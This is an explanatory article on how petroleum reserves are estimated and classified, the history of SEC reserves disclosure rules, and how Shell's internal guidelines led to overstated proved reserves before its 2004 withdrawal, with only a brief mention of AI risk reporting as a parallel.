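# Oil and gas reserves disclosure rules, the 2004 Shell reserves scandal, and their use as a precedent for AI capability and risk estimates

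## Reserves estimates and why companies publish them

Oil and gas reserves are the quantities of petroleum that a company expects to recover and sell from fields it has already found. The oil sits in the pores of rock, often a mile or more underground, and nobody knows exactly how much a field will yield until its last well shuts down. Oil companies with shares on American exchanges still have to publish a reserves figure every year, so their engineers estimate it from wells, pressure readings and past production. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, sets how certain a company must be of recovering oil before it may count that oil as "proved".

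According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004), Royal Dutch/Shell withdrew 4.47 billion barrels of oil equivalent (a unit that combines oil and gas by energy content) from its proved reserves between January and May 2004 because they did not meet the SEC's standard. This was about 23% of the proved reserves it had reported for 2002. People who want AI developers to publish estimates of their models' capabilities and risks now look to the case because AI developers also report on something outsiders cannot easily inspect and also gain from flattering numbers.

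### How engineers estimate recoverable oil

Before a field has produced anything, an engineer can work out roughly how much oil the rock holds and then judge what fraction of it will come out. The volumetric formula does the first part:

N = 7,758 × A × h × φ × (1 − Sw) ÷ Bo

N is the oil originally in place, in barrels as they would measure at the surface. The other terms are:

- A, the area of the field in acres. Engineers draw its outline from seismic surveys, which map rock layers by bouncing sound off them, and from the wells that hit or missed the oil.
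- h, the net pay: the thickness in feet of the rock that holds producible oil. It comes from well logs, the readings of instruments that a crew lowers down the hole.
- φ, the porosity, or the fraction of the rock that is empty space between the grains. Logs give it, and so do cores, the cylinders of rock that a crew cuts out and sends to a laboratory.
- Sw, the water saturation, the fraction of that empty space that water fills. Salty water conducts electricity and oil does not, so engineers read it mainly from the rock's electrical resistance.
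- Bo, the formation volume factor: how many barrels underground make one barrel at the surface. Oil shrinks on the way up because gas bubbles out of it. A fluid sample settles the value.
- 7,758, the number of barrels that fit in one acre-foot.

For example, a field might cover 1,000 acres, with 50 feet of pay, a porosity of 0.2, a water saturation of 0.3 and a formation volume factor of 1.2. The rock's volume is 50,000 acre-feet, or 388 million barrels. Pores make up a fifth of that (77.6 million barrels), and oil fills 70% of the pores (54.3 million). Dividing by 1.2 to account for the oil's shrinkage at the surface gives about 45 million barrels in place.

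Most of the oil will stay in the ground. The company will get 9.1 million barrels if it recovers 20%, 13.6 million at 30%, and 15.8 million at 35%. The largest estimate is three-quarters bigger than the smallest, even though the rock is the same in all three cases.

The inputs to the formula are also uncertain. A typical well is about eight and a half inches across, so a single well through this field covers roughly one part in 110 million of its area, and engineers have to interpolate between wells. Because the formula multiplies its terms, an engineer who sets area, thickness and porosity each 10% too high gets a result 33% too high.

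The industry's usual reference, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Resources Management System* (2018), or PRMS, which several professional societies sponsor together, gives two ways to estimate the recovery factor: a computer model of the reservoir, or analogy with other fields. For an analogy, an engineer looks for fields that have already produced for years and that resemble the new one in rock type, depth, pressure, fluid, development plan and the force that pushes oil to the wells (such as expanding gas or water rising from below), then uses their performance to estimate the new field's. The Society of Petroleum Engineers does not require every feature to match, but it recommends using several analogues rather than one, because the spread among them gives some idea of the uncertainty. It also wants the engineer to document the differences as well as the similarities. That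 seems wise, since the person choosing the comparison often works for the company that would like a high estimate.

Estimates can draw on better evidence once wells are flowing. A well's output usually falls as the pressure drops, and a decline curve projects that fall forward to the point where revenue no longer covers the cost of running the well. The projection needs only monthly production, operating costs and a price, which are easy to obtain. If output falls at a constant proportional rate D, the oil still to come is the current rate minus the final rate, divided by D. Suppose a well makes 1,000 barrels a day, declines at a continuous 15% a year and no longer covers its running costs at 50 barrels a day. It will produce about 950 × 365 ÷ 0.15, or 2.3 million, more barrels over some 20 years.

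Many wells decline fast at first and more slowly later, though, and for those engineers fit a hyperbolic curve:

q(t) = q₀ ÷ (1 + bDt)^(1/b)

Here q₀ is the starting rate, t is time in years, D is now the decline rate at the start, and b sets how quickly the decline flattens. With b at 0.5 and the same 15% starting decline, the estimate for the same well rises from 2.3 million barrels to about 3.8 million, produced over 46 years. After two years, the constant-rate curve gives 741 barrels a day and the hyperbolic curve gives 756, a gap that month-to-month noise would hide. An engineer can therefore fit two years of data in good faith and still misestimate one well by more than a million barrels. The Society of Petroleum Engineers therefore wants a sufficient period of stable operation before anyone relies on the method, and urges care with very tight rocks such as shale, where the early flow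 pattern lasts a long time.

Material balance estimates reserves from pressure. In a sealed gas reservoir, pressure divided by z (a correction for the way real gas compresses) falls in a straight line as gas is produced. If that quotient starts at 4,000 pounds per square inch and drops to 3,200 after the company has produced 20 billion cubic feet, a fifth of the gas has been produced, so the reservoir began with 100 billion. If the company expects to abandon the field when the quotient reaches 800, it will recover 80 billion in total, of which 60 billion remain. The method needs reliable pressure readings over time, accurate production totals, and laboratory data on the fluid. Given those, the Society of Petroleum Engineers thinks the method may give very reliable results for a simple, permeable gas reservoir. It is much less confident about reservoirs that water can enter, because the water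 keeps the pressure up and an engineer who misses it will overestimate the reservoir's size.

Reservoir simulation is a more rigorous form of material balance. Engineers divide the reservoir into many small cells, give each one a porosity, a saturation and a permeability (how easily fluid moves through the rock), and compute the flow from cell to cell over time. They then adjust these values until the model reproduces the field's recorded pressures and production, which is called history matching. The model can be a good predictor when the history is long, but many different sets of values will match a short history and give different forecasts for the next twenty years. The model's detail can then make it look better founded than it is.

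The Society of Petroleum Engineers says the range of reserves estimates should generally narrow as production and pressure data arrive, although this does not always happen. It also advises using more than one estimation method, since agreement between methods is a reason for confidence.

### Ranges and categories

An engineer can express a reserves estimate as a single figure or a range. In a deterministic estimate, the engineer picks one value for each input and gets one answer, often doing this three times for a low, a best and a high case. Alternatively, the engineer divides the field into segments by how well the company knows them, putting the rock around existing wells in the most certain category and rock further away in less certain ones.

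Engineers can divide a reservoir into segments by depth, for example. If the discovery well in the 1,000-acre example stopped 35 feet into the oil layer, nobody has seen the other 15 feet. Under the PRMS, the proved quantity normally ends at the deepest oil that a well has found, called the lowest known hydrocarbons, unless pressure data or similarly definitive evidence shows that the oil extends deeper. Without such evidence, engineers would base the proved figure on 31.7 million barrels in place instead of 45 million. For deterministic estimates like this one, they judge whether confidence is high or lower but don't state a probability.

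In a probabilistic estimate, the engineer gives each input a distribution of possible values. A computer draws a value from every distribution, runs the formula, and repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a distribution of recoverable quantities. The triangular distribution needs only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. In slides on the method, the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers (2019) described it as the most common choice when data are scarce, but warned that it can badly misstate an input whose true distribution is lopsided. Inputs can also depend on one another. If the thickest part of a field tends to have the poorest porosity, a simulation that draws thickness and porosity independently will get the spread of the results wrong.

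Engineers report the outcome as three quantities, P90, P50 and P10. Actual recovery has a 90% chance of being at least P90, a 50% chance of being at least P50, and a 10% chance of being at least P10. P90 is the smallest of the three because recovery is more likely to reach a smaller quantity.

With only one uncertain input, the range can be calculated without a computer. If the 45 million barrels in place are fixed and the recovery factor follows a triangular distribution from 20% to 35%, with 30% most likely, the P90 recovery factor is 23.9%, or 10.8 million barrels. The P50 is 28.7%, or 13.0 million, and the P10 is 32.3%, or 14.6 million. The most likely outcome, 13.6 million barrels, is higher than the P50 because the distribution stretches further on the low side. In a real estimate, area, thickness, porosity and other inputs would also vary, making the range much wider.

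Proved reserves are the quantities that engineers are reasonably certain can be recovered commercially. For probabilistic estimates, the PRMS sets the threshold at a 90% or greater chance of recovering at least that much. The SEC's legal definition, which binds listed companies, differs in some respects. Probable reserves are additional, less certain quantities, and actual recovery is equally likely to be above or below the sum of proved and probable. Possible reserves are less certain still, and there should be at least a 10% chance that recovery reaches the sum of all three. In the example, the company would have 10.8 million barrels proved, 2.2 million probable and 1.6 million possible. Engineers write the running totals as 1P, 2P and 3P, so 2P is 13.0 million.

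Under the PRMS, oil or gas counts as reserves only if it is discovered, recoverable, commercial to produce, and still in the ground. The company also needs a development project and has to show a firm intention to carry it out, with five years as the benchmark for starting. Oil or gas that a company has found but cannot yet develop commercially, perhaps because there is no buyer for the gas or no approved plan, counts as contingent resources. Deposits that geologists suspect exist but nobody has found count as prospective resources.

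A field can therefore lose all its reserves without any engineer changing their view of its geology. In *Shell's reserves revision* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2004), Ferruh Demirmen, a consultant who had retired from Shell a decade earlier, distinguished estimating reserves from classifying them and argued that Shell had put its volumes in the wrong category rather than miscalculated them. He thought investors could take some comfort from that, though he found little justification for most of the original bookings. He considered both steps quite subjective and estimation much the harder of the two, and he called the industry's record of estimating fields before production "dismal".

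Engineers also classify reserves by how much money the company still has to spend to recover them. Developed reserves are those that existing wells and equipment can recover. Some are already producing. Others sit behind a closed valve, or beside an existing well in a layer the crew has not yet opened, and need only minor work. Undeveloped reserves need new wells or some other large expenditure, judged relative to the cost of drilling and completing a new well. This classification is independent of the others, so proved reserves may be developed or undeveloped. Proved undeveloped reserves are awkward because the company claims high confidence in oil it will recover only if it spends a lot of money, and whether it does so is partly its own choice.

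### Why proved figures do not simply add

Companies own many fields and publish one total. Adding up the average estimates for each field gives the average for the total, but the same method does not work for P90s.

Suppose a company has ten independent fields, and the recoverable oil in each is normally distributed with a mean of 100 million barrels and a standard deviation of 25 million. The P90 of a normal distribution is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so each field has a P90 of 68 million barrels, and the ten P90s add up to 680 million. The total has a mean of 1,000 million barrels, but its standard deviation is only 25 × √10, or about 79 million, because high and low outcomes in different fields partly offset each other. The P90 of the total is therefore 1,000 − 1.28 × 79, or about 899 million barrels.

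| Millions of barrels | P90 | P50 | P10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | 68 | 100 | 132 |
| Ten fields, individual figures added | 680 | 1,000 | 1,320 |
| Ten independent fields, taken as a total | 899 | 1,000 | 1,101 |
| Ten fields with a correlation of 0.5, taken as a total | 762 | 1,000 | 1,238 |

Adding the fields' P90s gives a total 219 million barrels below what the company can be 90% sure of, and adding the P10s overstates the high case by the same amount. Engineers call this the portfolio effect. It shrinks as the fields become more correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the P90 of the total is 762 million barrels, and if the fields all rise and fall together, it is 680 million, the same as the sum of the P90s.

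Guidance on how to add reserves estimates conflicts, or at least differs by purpose. *Recently Released Guidelines Supplement Petroleum Resources Management System*, a summary in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, reports that the engineering societies' 2011 guidelines favour probabilistic addition for proved and 3P totals, provided that the engineer allows for correlations, and simple arithmetic for 2P totals. Those guidelines cover adding wells and reservoirs up to the field or project level. For published totals above that level, the PRMS recommends adding each category arithmetically and cautioning readers that the proved total may be very conservative.

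Companies have a financial interest in which method they use. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Probabilistic reserves definitions, practices need further refinement* presents the argument that companies using probabilities can legitimately report somewhat higher proved reserves, because traditional techniques understate them. That may well be right about expected barrels. But an engineer who treats related fields as independent will overstate the P90 of the total, and an outsider would have trouble checking the correlations. The cruder rule at least doesn't let the company choose a correlation.

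The arithmetic also helps in judging a large withdrawal of reported reserves. If the ten fields were independent and their P90s accurate, the chance of recovering less than 680 million barrels in total would be about 1 in 40,000. Real fields share prices, governments and geology, so the true chance is higher. Still, if a company with hundreds of fields falls a fifth short of the simple sum of its proved figures, something probably pushed many of the estimates in the same direction, such as a common assumption or a lax internal rule, rather than separate bad luck at each field. Errors of that sort do not cancel out when the company adds up its estimates.

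### Who uses the figure

The SEC intends reserves disclosures for investors. An oil company's main asset is the oil it has yet to produce, but its balance sheet mostly records what it spent finding and developing that oil, which may bear little relation to what the oil is worth. Investors can compare proved reserves across companies and divide them by annual production to estimate roughly how many years a company could keep producing without finding more.

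Lenders also use the low estimate. Banks lend to smaller producers against their fields, and they care far more about the oil that will almost certainly be produced than about the upside. The Society of Petroleum Engineers notes that companies generally use the best estimate, proved plus probable, to decide whether a project goes ahead. Demirmen objected that managers choose projects on the mean or expected volume while investors see only the proved part. He wanted companies to publish either the mean or, as he said Canada was then starting to do, probable and possible reserves as well as proved. The argument against this is that the less certain categories give optimistic managers more room to report high figures. Demirmen did not want to loosen the definition of proved reserves, which he considered adequate and necessary to protect investors.

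Accountants need proved reserves for a more mechanical reason. A company does not charge the cost of a field against profit in the year it spends the money. It spreads the cost over the barrels, a charge that accountants call depletion. Say a field cost $600 million and has 30 million proved barrels. Each barrel then carries $20 of cost, and in a year when the field produces 3 million barrels the company deducts $60 million from its profit. If its engineers had booked 40 million proved barrels, the charge would be $15 a barrel and $45 million for the year, and reported profit before tax would be $15 million higher with no change in the oil sold or the cash received. (American rules are a little finer than this. Under the method that most large companies use, the cost of wells goes over developed barrels only, and the cost of acquiring the acreage goes over all proved barrels, so overstating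 undeveloped reserves lifts profit by less.)

Investors probably watch the reserves replacement ratio more closely than any other number. It is the proved reserves added in a period divided by production in that period. For example, a company might start the year with 1,000 million barrels of oil equivalent and produce 100 million. It adds 70 million from new discoveries, 30 million by raising its estimates for old fields and 20 million by buying a field. Its ratio is 120 ÷ 100, or 120%, and it ends the year with 1,020 million. Without the purchase, the ratio is 100%, which means that the company's own exploration and engineering just kept pace with its production.

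The ratio is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. For this company, raising the estimate of opening reserves by 1%, well within the error of any method described above, adds 10 million barrels to the top of the fraction and ten percentage points to the result. Removing barrels that no longer qualify, which the industry calls de-booking, lowers the ratio. If the company had to de-book 80 million barrels in the same year, its ratio would fall from 120% to 40%. A manager with a weak year and a doubtful field on the books therefore has a reason to delay de-booking.

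The reserves replacement ratio turns negative when a company's downward revisions to its reserves exceed its additions. Shell originally reported a ratio of 56% for 1999, and the corrected figure was −5%. The SEC called the ratio a key performance indicator in the industry and said Shell overstated its reserves partly because it wanted to maintain the appearance of a strong ratio.

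## 1975 to 2001: the SEC defines proved reserves

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States over its support for Israel in that month's war, and by early 1974 the world price of oil had roughly quadrupled. American officials had to decide whether to control prices, ration fuel or subsidise drilling, and they had few figures of their own on how much oil the companies had left or what it cost to find more. Most reserves figures came from the industry's trade associations.

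Congress responded with the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which became law on 22 December 1975. Section 503 gave the SEC 24 months to ensure that oil and gas producers followed common accounting practices, so that the government could build "a reliable energy data base". Congress wanted each company to report its costs and revenues for every stage of work, from prospecting to production, separating American from foreign operations. It also wanted companies to disclose their reserves, so that officials could compare what a company had spent with what it had found. The SEC could write the practices itself or rely on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards.

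The reserves rules therefore began as energy policy, and investors, who now use them most, were a secondary concern in the Act. The heading of Rule 4-10, the SEC rule that defines proved reserves, still names the 1975 Act alongside the securities laws (eCFR, *Financial accounting and reporting for oil and gas producing activities*).

### The quarrel over dry holes

Oil companies' accounts were hard to compare because companies accounted differently for the cost of wells that found nothing. Suppose a company drills five wells at $10 million each, and only one finds oil, in a field of 10 million barrels. Under the "successful efforts" method, the company charges the $40 million for the four dry holes against profit at once and carries forward only the other $10 million. Under the "full cost" method, it counts the dry holes as part of the cost of finding the field and carries forward all $50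 million. If it produces a million barrels in the first year, it reports costs of $41 million for that year under successful efforts and $5 million under full cost, although the wells, the oil and the cash are the same.

According to the SEC Historical Society, surveys showed that roughly half of the companies used each method. Small producers preferred full cost because they feared that successful efforts would make their reported profits lower and more erratic, which would drive away the people who financed their drilling. In December 1977, the FASB issued Statement 19, which allowed only successful efforts. Small producers protested and enlisted members of Congress, the Department of Energy and the Federal Trade Commission. The Department of Justice (1978) also sent the SEC comments, citing the SEC's statutory duty to consider effects on competition. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting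 Office (GAO), argued in *Oil and Gas Accounting Standards* (1978) that the SEC should consider such economic effects, but that its main job was to give investors and policymakers comparable information, and that this required a single method.

The SEC concluded in its *Decision on Financial Accounting and Reporting Requirements for Oil and Gas Producers* (1978), a summary of its meeting of 29 August, that neither accounting method gave investors enough useful information. This was reasonable, because a company that spends $10 million and finds a giant field records the same asset as one that spends $10 million and finds a small one. Instead of requiring a single method, the SEC let companies keep whichever one they used and required all of them to publish the same supplementary data about their reserves.

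The SEC made this official two days later in Accounting Series Release 253, which contained the first version of the rule. In December 1978, Release 257 brought the definition of proved reserves closer to the industry's own terms. The SEC defended overruling the FASB by arguing that the 1975 Act had changed the usual relationship between them. The SEC Historical Society notes that some observers found this argument tortured, since the Act expressly allowed the SEC to rely on the FASB.

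### Reserve recognition accounting

The SEC wanted to go further. Under a method it called reserve recognition accounting, companies would put the value of their proved reserves on the balance sheet and count increases in that value as income. A company would therefore record most of its profit when it found oil rather than when it sold the oil.

Schreider (1980), in *Oil & Gas Accounting*, a guide that the accounting firm Touche Ross published for its clients, worked through an example. A new company drills two wells. One is dry, and the other finds 94,000 barrels that it will produce over the following three years. Oil sells for $40 a barrel and costs $5 to lift. The accountant proceeds as follows:

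1. Multiply each future year's production by today's price and discount the result at 10% a year. This gives $3,166,560.
2. Subtract the future costs of developing and producing the oil and restoring the site, discounted in the same way: $440,285.
3. Subtract the $390,000 that the company spent during the year on the two wells and the discovery, leaving $2,336,275.
4. Subtract tax of $1,069,253.

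Under reserve recognition, the company reports a profit of $1,267,022 in a year when it sells no oil. Under successful efforts, it would show a loss of $175,000 before tax, the cost of the dry hole and its geological work. In the second year it sells 44,000 barrels for $1.85 million, but its profit under reserve recognition falls by more than two-thirds, to $390,577, because it had already counted most of the value of that oil.

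First-year profit also depends almost entirely on an engineer's estimate. If the engineer had estimated the discovery to be 10% smaller, profit before tax would have been about $277,000, or 12%, lower. The errors described in the previous section can easily exceed 10% for a field with no production history.

When the SEC announced the plan, its chairman, Harold Williams, acknowledged that the method might not prove feasible because valuations of reserves are inherently imprecise. The SEC Historical Society quotes a blunter objection, which called it "a radical, untested and impractical idea". The SEC decided to test the method. From the end of 1979, companies had to publish a summary of their results under reserve recognition alongside their normal accounts, in any reasonable format, and the SEC would use the experience to decide whether to require it in the accounts themselves. Companies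 could leave these figures unaudited for the first year. A legal safe harbour also protected them from liability for the valuations unless they had prepared them without a reasonable basis or disclosed them in bad faith.

In February 1981 the SEC dropped the plan and asked the FASB to work out a package of disclosures. The most likely reason is the one Williams had given in 1978, since nobody had found a way to make the estimates precise enough to use in calculating a company's reported profit. The FASB issued the package in November 1982 as Statement of Financial Accounting Standards 69 (FAS 69). Under FAS 69, changes in the value of reserves do not count towards reported profit. Companies must publish supplementary tables showing their proved reserves at the start and end of each year, the changes from revisions, discoveries, purchases, sales and production, and a discounted value for the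 reserves, called the standardized measure.

### The standardized measure

The standardized measure resembles the first two steps of the example above, with tax deducted. CapEdge reproduces the current accounting standard, which sets the rules for the inputs. A company uses the same price as in its reserves estimate and may include future price changes only where a contract already fixes them. It bases development and production costs on year-end costs and assumes that economic conditions will not change. After subtracting income tax, every company discounts the cash flow at 10%.

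For example, a company might expect to produce a million barrels a year for ten years at a cost of $30 a barrel, with a tax rate of 25%. The table shows its cash flow at two oil prices, assuming the cash arrives at the end of each year.

| Millions of dollars | Oil at $60 | Oil at $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per year | 60 | 40 |
| Costs per year | 30 | 30 |
| Tax per year | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Net cash per year | 22.5 | 7.5 |
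| Total over ten years | 225 | 75 |
| Standardized measure | 138 | 46 |

The last row is the annual cash multiplied by 6.14, the present value of a dollar a year for ten years at 10%. When the price falls by a third, the standardized measure falls by two-thirds, because costs stay the same and the whole loss comes out of the margin.

The measure is a poor guide to what a field would sell for. It leaves out probable and possible reserves and the buyer's expectations about future prices, and it applies the same 10% discount rate to a field in Texas as to one in a country at risk of civil war. A buyer who wanted a 15% return would value the $60 case at $113 million. The measure's advantage is that two companies with the same barrels, costs and taxes report the same value, however optimistic their managers are.

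### What the original definition required

The SEC took most of its wording from the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Definitions of Proved Reserves for Property Evaluation* (1965), which defined proved reserves as the quantities that geological and engineering data show, with reasonable certainty, to be recoverable from known reservoirs under existing economic and operating conditions. The SEC moved its nearly identical definition to Rule 4-10 in 1980. The engineers described their estimates as "strictly technical judgments" that should lean neither towards caution nor towards optimism, but the SEC's staff later interpreted the definition much more cautiously.

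"Reasonable certainty" covers the general doubt about whether the oil will be recovered. The SEC attached no probability to the phrase and did not define it until 2008, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same field qualified. The other clauses are narrower and leave less to judgment, and most set a limit that applies however confident the engineer is.

The words "known reservoirs" exclude oil that nobody has found. A company could not book reserves in an undrilled structure, even if it looked exactly like the productive field next door on a seismic image. Even a drilled reservoir counted only if actual production or a conclusive formation test supported it. In a formation test, the crew lets fluid flow from the rock under controlled conditions and measures the result. Congress had wanted a single data base, and the federal energy statisticians' *Definitions, Sources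 and Explanatory Notes* applied the same test to gas from coal seams. The SEC also excluded bitumen and other non-traditional resources from its definition of oil and gas production, so a company mining Canada's oil sands could not count them as proved oil reserves even when it knew precisely how much was there.

Companies had to use prices and costs on the date of the estimate, usually the last day of the financial year. In the example above, the company has 10 million proved barrels if oil sells for $60 that day and none if it sells for $29, because each barrel costs $30 to produce. The rule didn't reduce uncertainty about future prices, but it stopped companies from choosing their own forecasts, which would let an optimistic management report more oil than a cautious one with the same fields. In *Modernization of the Oil and Gas Reporting Requirements* (2008), the SEC said it kept historical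 prices to make companies' reserves comparable, although Canada's rules and the engineers' own system allowed more choice. Because the original rule used a single day's price, a cold snap in late December could raise a company's reported gas reserves by raising the price of gas. The SEC has since replaced the single day with a 12-month average.

The "lowest known hydrocarbons" clause set a depth limit on proved reserves when it was uncertain how far down the oil went. In the previous section's example, this limit cut the estimate of oil in place from 45 million barrels to 31.7 million.

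A similar limit applied horizontally. The proved area consisted of the part that wells had outlined, plus the immediately adjoining rock if the data gave reasonable grounds to think it would produce economically. Rock layers change over short distances, and faults that break them up can block flow, so a well on one side of a fault is weak evidence about the other.

The SEC's staff took both limits seriously. The reserves consultancy Ryder Scott (2014) published slides with the questions that staff sent to oil companies about their reserves at the end of 2002. The staff asked for every volume that a company had booked below the lowest known hydrocarbons or in undrilled fault blocks. For undeveloped locations that the company had drilled since, they asked for the planned and actual spending on each well and an explanation of any difference above 1%.

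The SEC set two tests for undrilled locations. Regulators usually divide a field into drilling units, each allotted to one well. A company could book an undrilled unit next to a productive one if it was reasonably certain that a well there would produce. For units further away, it had to demonstrate "with certainty" that the productive rock was continuous, which is a stricter standard than the one in the definition itself. For example, a company might drill one successful well near the middle of a field with 100 units in a ten-by-ten square, each good for 200,000 barrels. It could then book 200,000 barrels as developed and up to 1.6 million as undeveloped in the eight surrounding units. The other 91 units might hold 18.2 million barrels, but the company could book them only if it met the certainty test. A second successful well three units away would add up to 1.8 million barrels to its proved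 reserves.

This clause kept companies from extrapolating from a few wells to a whole region. It was probably too strict for rock that is continuous over large areas, such as many shales. Most commenters on the SEC's proposals in 2008 wanted some change to the rules, and the SEC addressed the certainty requirement and other complaints in its *Modernization of Oil and Gas Reporting* (2009).

A company could not count extra oil from methods such as injecting water as proved until a pilot project or a working installation in the reservoir had supported the engineers' analysis. According to the SEC's 2004 order against Shell, companies also had to back computer models with sufficient evidence from similar reservoirs or from actual performance. A simulation can match a short production history and still forecast badly.

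Companies could not disclose any other category of reserves in SEC filings unless state or foreign law required it. This stopped them from listing a large, doubtful number beside a small, solid one, but it also left investors reading the filings with a single low figure for each company and no indication of how much more oil or gas there might be. Schreider notes an exception that let a company publish an estimated value for acreage without proved reserves if it disclosed the basis of the estimate, though it couldn't say how many barrels it thought were there. The ban covered only SEC filings, so managers could still talk about larger resources in presentations.

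### The staff guidance of 2000 and 2001

The 1978 definition deals mostly with geology and gives little guidance on whether a pipeline will be built. By the late 1990s companies were finding large gas fields where the geology was clear, but customers were so far away that it was unclear whether the gas would be sold. The SEC's staff addressed this in two documents, dated 30 June 2000 and 31 March 2001, which the 2004 order quotes at length.

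The staff started with the meaning of reasonable certainty. They wrote that as more data arrive, an upward revision should be "much more likely" than a downward one. Outsiders can use this to roughly check a company's estimates, because the FAS 69 tables list revisions separately from discoveries. If the estimates are cautious enough, revisions should be positive in most years. The check is imperfect because the tables combine engineering revisions with changes caused by the oil price, but a long run of negative revisions at steady prices would be hard to explain.

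Under the guidance, a lack of buyers could by itself keep oil or gas out of the proved category. In frontier areas, a company had to show reasonable certainty that a market existed, and that an economic way of extracting, treating and transporting the product existed or was likely to exist soon.

The company also had to be committed to building the necessary facilities. The SEC staff said evidence of this commitment could include signed sales contracts, requests for construction bids, firm timetables, approved spending and environmental permits. They also required reasonable certainty that the company would obtain financing. A long delay or little progress on the ground could count against the company. If it had booked a field's reserves and then left the field undeveloped for years, it was supposed to reconsider whether the field still qualified.

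Outside the United States, governments often grant the right to produce for a fixed term. If a company expects to produce 10 million barrels a year for 25 years but its licence ends after 10, it can book 100 million barrels, and booking the other 150 million depends on renewal. The staff's last point was that companies could not assume renewal unless there was "a long and clear track record" of governments granting it as a matter of course.

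These documents interpreted the rule, but the five commissioners had not adopted them as rules. A company could argue that the 1978 text did not mention signed contracts or project finance. I think this argument would have been weak on a plain reading of the text, because oil that nobody has arranged to sell is hard to call reasonably certain to be recovered under existing economic conditions.

### The engineers' definitions of 1997

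The SEC kept its 1978 wording, but the Society of Petroleum Engineers revised its definitions in 1997. Its *Petroleum Reserves Definitions*, which the World Petroleum Congresses also approved, kept the term "reasonable certainty" and defined it as a high degree of confidence for a single estimate, or at least a 90% probability of recovering at least the estimated quantity for a probabilistic estimate. The PRMS uses the same 90% threshold.

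| | SEC rule and staff guidance by 2001 | Engineers' definitions of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Reasonable certainty, with no probability | High confidence, or at least a 90% probability |
| Prices | Price on the date of the estimate | An average over a period is acceptable |
| Evidence of production | Actual production or a conclusive formation test | The same in general, but well logs or cores suffice in certain cases if similar reservoirs nearby produce |
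| Route to market | Commitment to build, and reasonable certainty of financing | Reasonable expectation that the facilities will exist |
| Probable and possible reserves | Not allowed in filings | Separate categories with their own definitions |

The two standards can produce quite different estimates for the same field. Suppose the engineers in the earlier example have good reason to think there is a 90% chance that the oil extends at least 45 feet down, though the only well stopped at 35. If they used 45 feet as the low case, they would start from 40.7 million barrels in place. Under the SEC's depth limit they would start from 31.7 million, however confident they were about the next ten feet.

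The 90% test makes better use of what engineers know and gives reviewers a number to compare with results. But a reviewer can check the depth of a well in a few minutes, while checking a probability means going through the engineer's assumptions about every input. Companies that used probabilities in their planning had to convert their estimates before filing them in the United States. Shell, which had long estimated its reserves with probabilities, relied on internal guidelines for the conversion.

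## 1997 to 2003: how Shell booked reserves that were not proved

Shell had written its own guidelines for estimating and reporting reserves since at least the 1970s, and it trained its staff to follow them. Engineers in its operating units, the companies that ran its business in each country, used the guidelines to decide how much of their oil and gas was proved. Shell then filed the combined total with the SEC. If the guidelines differed from Rule 4-10, an engineer could follow them exactly and still produce a figure that broke the rule.

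By 1997 Shell's exploration and production business had reported a lower reserves replacement ratio than its competitors for several years. Its managers set up a "Value Creation Team", partly to find out whether Shell was more cautious than its rivals in reporting proved reserves. According to the SEC, the team found in 1998 that Shell was more conservative than its peers with developed reserves but "early in registering" undeveloped ones.

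Shell acted on the first finding but not on the second, which turned out to be the more important one. Undeveloped reserves made up 88% of the volumes Shell removed in its *Form 20-F/A (Amendment No. 1)*, the corrected version of its annual report for 2002.

### The 1998 guidelines

The team noted that Shell's American competitors all used deterministic methods for their published reserves, while Shell used probabilistic ones. Switching every field to deterministic methods would have made the figures directly comparable. The team expected the switch to raise developed reserves, but it also expected a fall in undeveloped reserves to offset some or all of that gain, so the published total "may not benefit significantly". The SEC found that Shell rejected the idea partly for this reason.

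Shell instead made a narrower change in its 1998 guidelines. They kept the probabilistic method for "immature" fields but told operating units to use more deterministic methods in "mature" ones, raising proved reserves there until they equalled expectation reserves, Shell's term for the most likely amount still to be recovered. A field generally counted as mature once its total production exceeded 30% of its expectation reserves. Taken literally, this rule would count a field as mature if it had produced 31 million barrels and had 100 million still to come, even though it had produced less than a quarter of its expected total.

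Suppose such a field's remaining oil is normally distributed with a mean of 100 million barrels and a standard deviation of 10 million. Its P90 is 87 million. The new guidelines raise its proved reserves from that figure to 100 million, a gain of 15%, without any new information about the field. The chance that the field will fall short of its proved figure rises from 10% to 50%.

Shell had some grounds for the change. Production history narrows the range of outcomes as a field ages, so the low estimate and the most likely one should converge. Adding up P90s across many fields also gives too low a total. Sir Philip Watts ran the exploration and production business until 2001 and then became Shell's chairman. In a defence reproduced in Mondaq's *Letter from Sir Philiip Watts to the FSA* (2004), his lawyers told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator, that Shell had made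 the 1998 changes with the involvement and support of its internal and external auditors.

But a company that books its most likely estimate should expect as many downward revisions as upward ones, and the SEC's staff wrote in 2000 that upward revisions to proved reserves should be much more likely. A company can treat its low and most likely estimates as converging only if its engineers have done the analysis to show it. The SEC found that some of Shell's operating units, particularly in Nigeria, raised their figures without that analysis.

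Shell's new guidelines accounted for nearly 40% of the proved reserves it added in 1998. Shell reported a reserves replacement ratio of 182% that year, which would have been about 110% under the old guidelines. From 1998 to 2001 the change added more than 1.2 billion boe. Shell told investors about it in one sentence beside the reserves tables in its 1998 annual report: "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998." Investors could not tell from this that the new guidelines had added about 70 points to the ratio.

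Still, the 1998 guidelines can't explain most of what Shell later withdrew. Its corrected figures show that proved reserves were already overstated by 3.13 billion boe at the end of 1997. Some of the 1998 increase probably remained after the correction, since the corrected ratio for that year is 134%. The larger problem predated 1998 and came from omissions in the guidelines.

### Where the guidelines departed from Rule 4-10

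The SEC compared Shell's guidelines with Rule 4-10 and the staff guidance of 2000 and 2001, and found gaps in five areas.

| | SEC rule and staff guidance | Shell's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Reasonable certainty that a market exists | No existing market needed in frontier areas until September 2003 |
| Commitment | Company committed to building the facilities | No commitment needed in frontier areas until September 2003 |
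| Government approvals | A clear record of governments granting them as a matter of course | Sufficient assurance not required through 2002 |
| Technical limits | Limits on depth and area, year-end prices, and evidence to support computer models and improved recovery | Looser in several respects |
| Reserves that no longer qualify | Company must remove them | Staff should "exert caution" in removing them |

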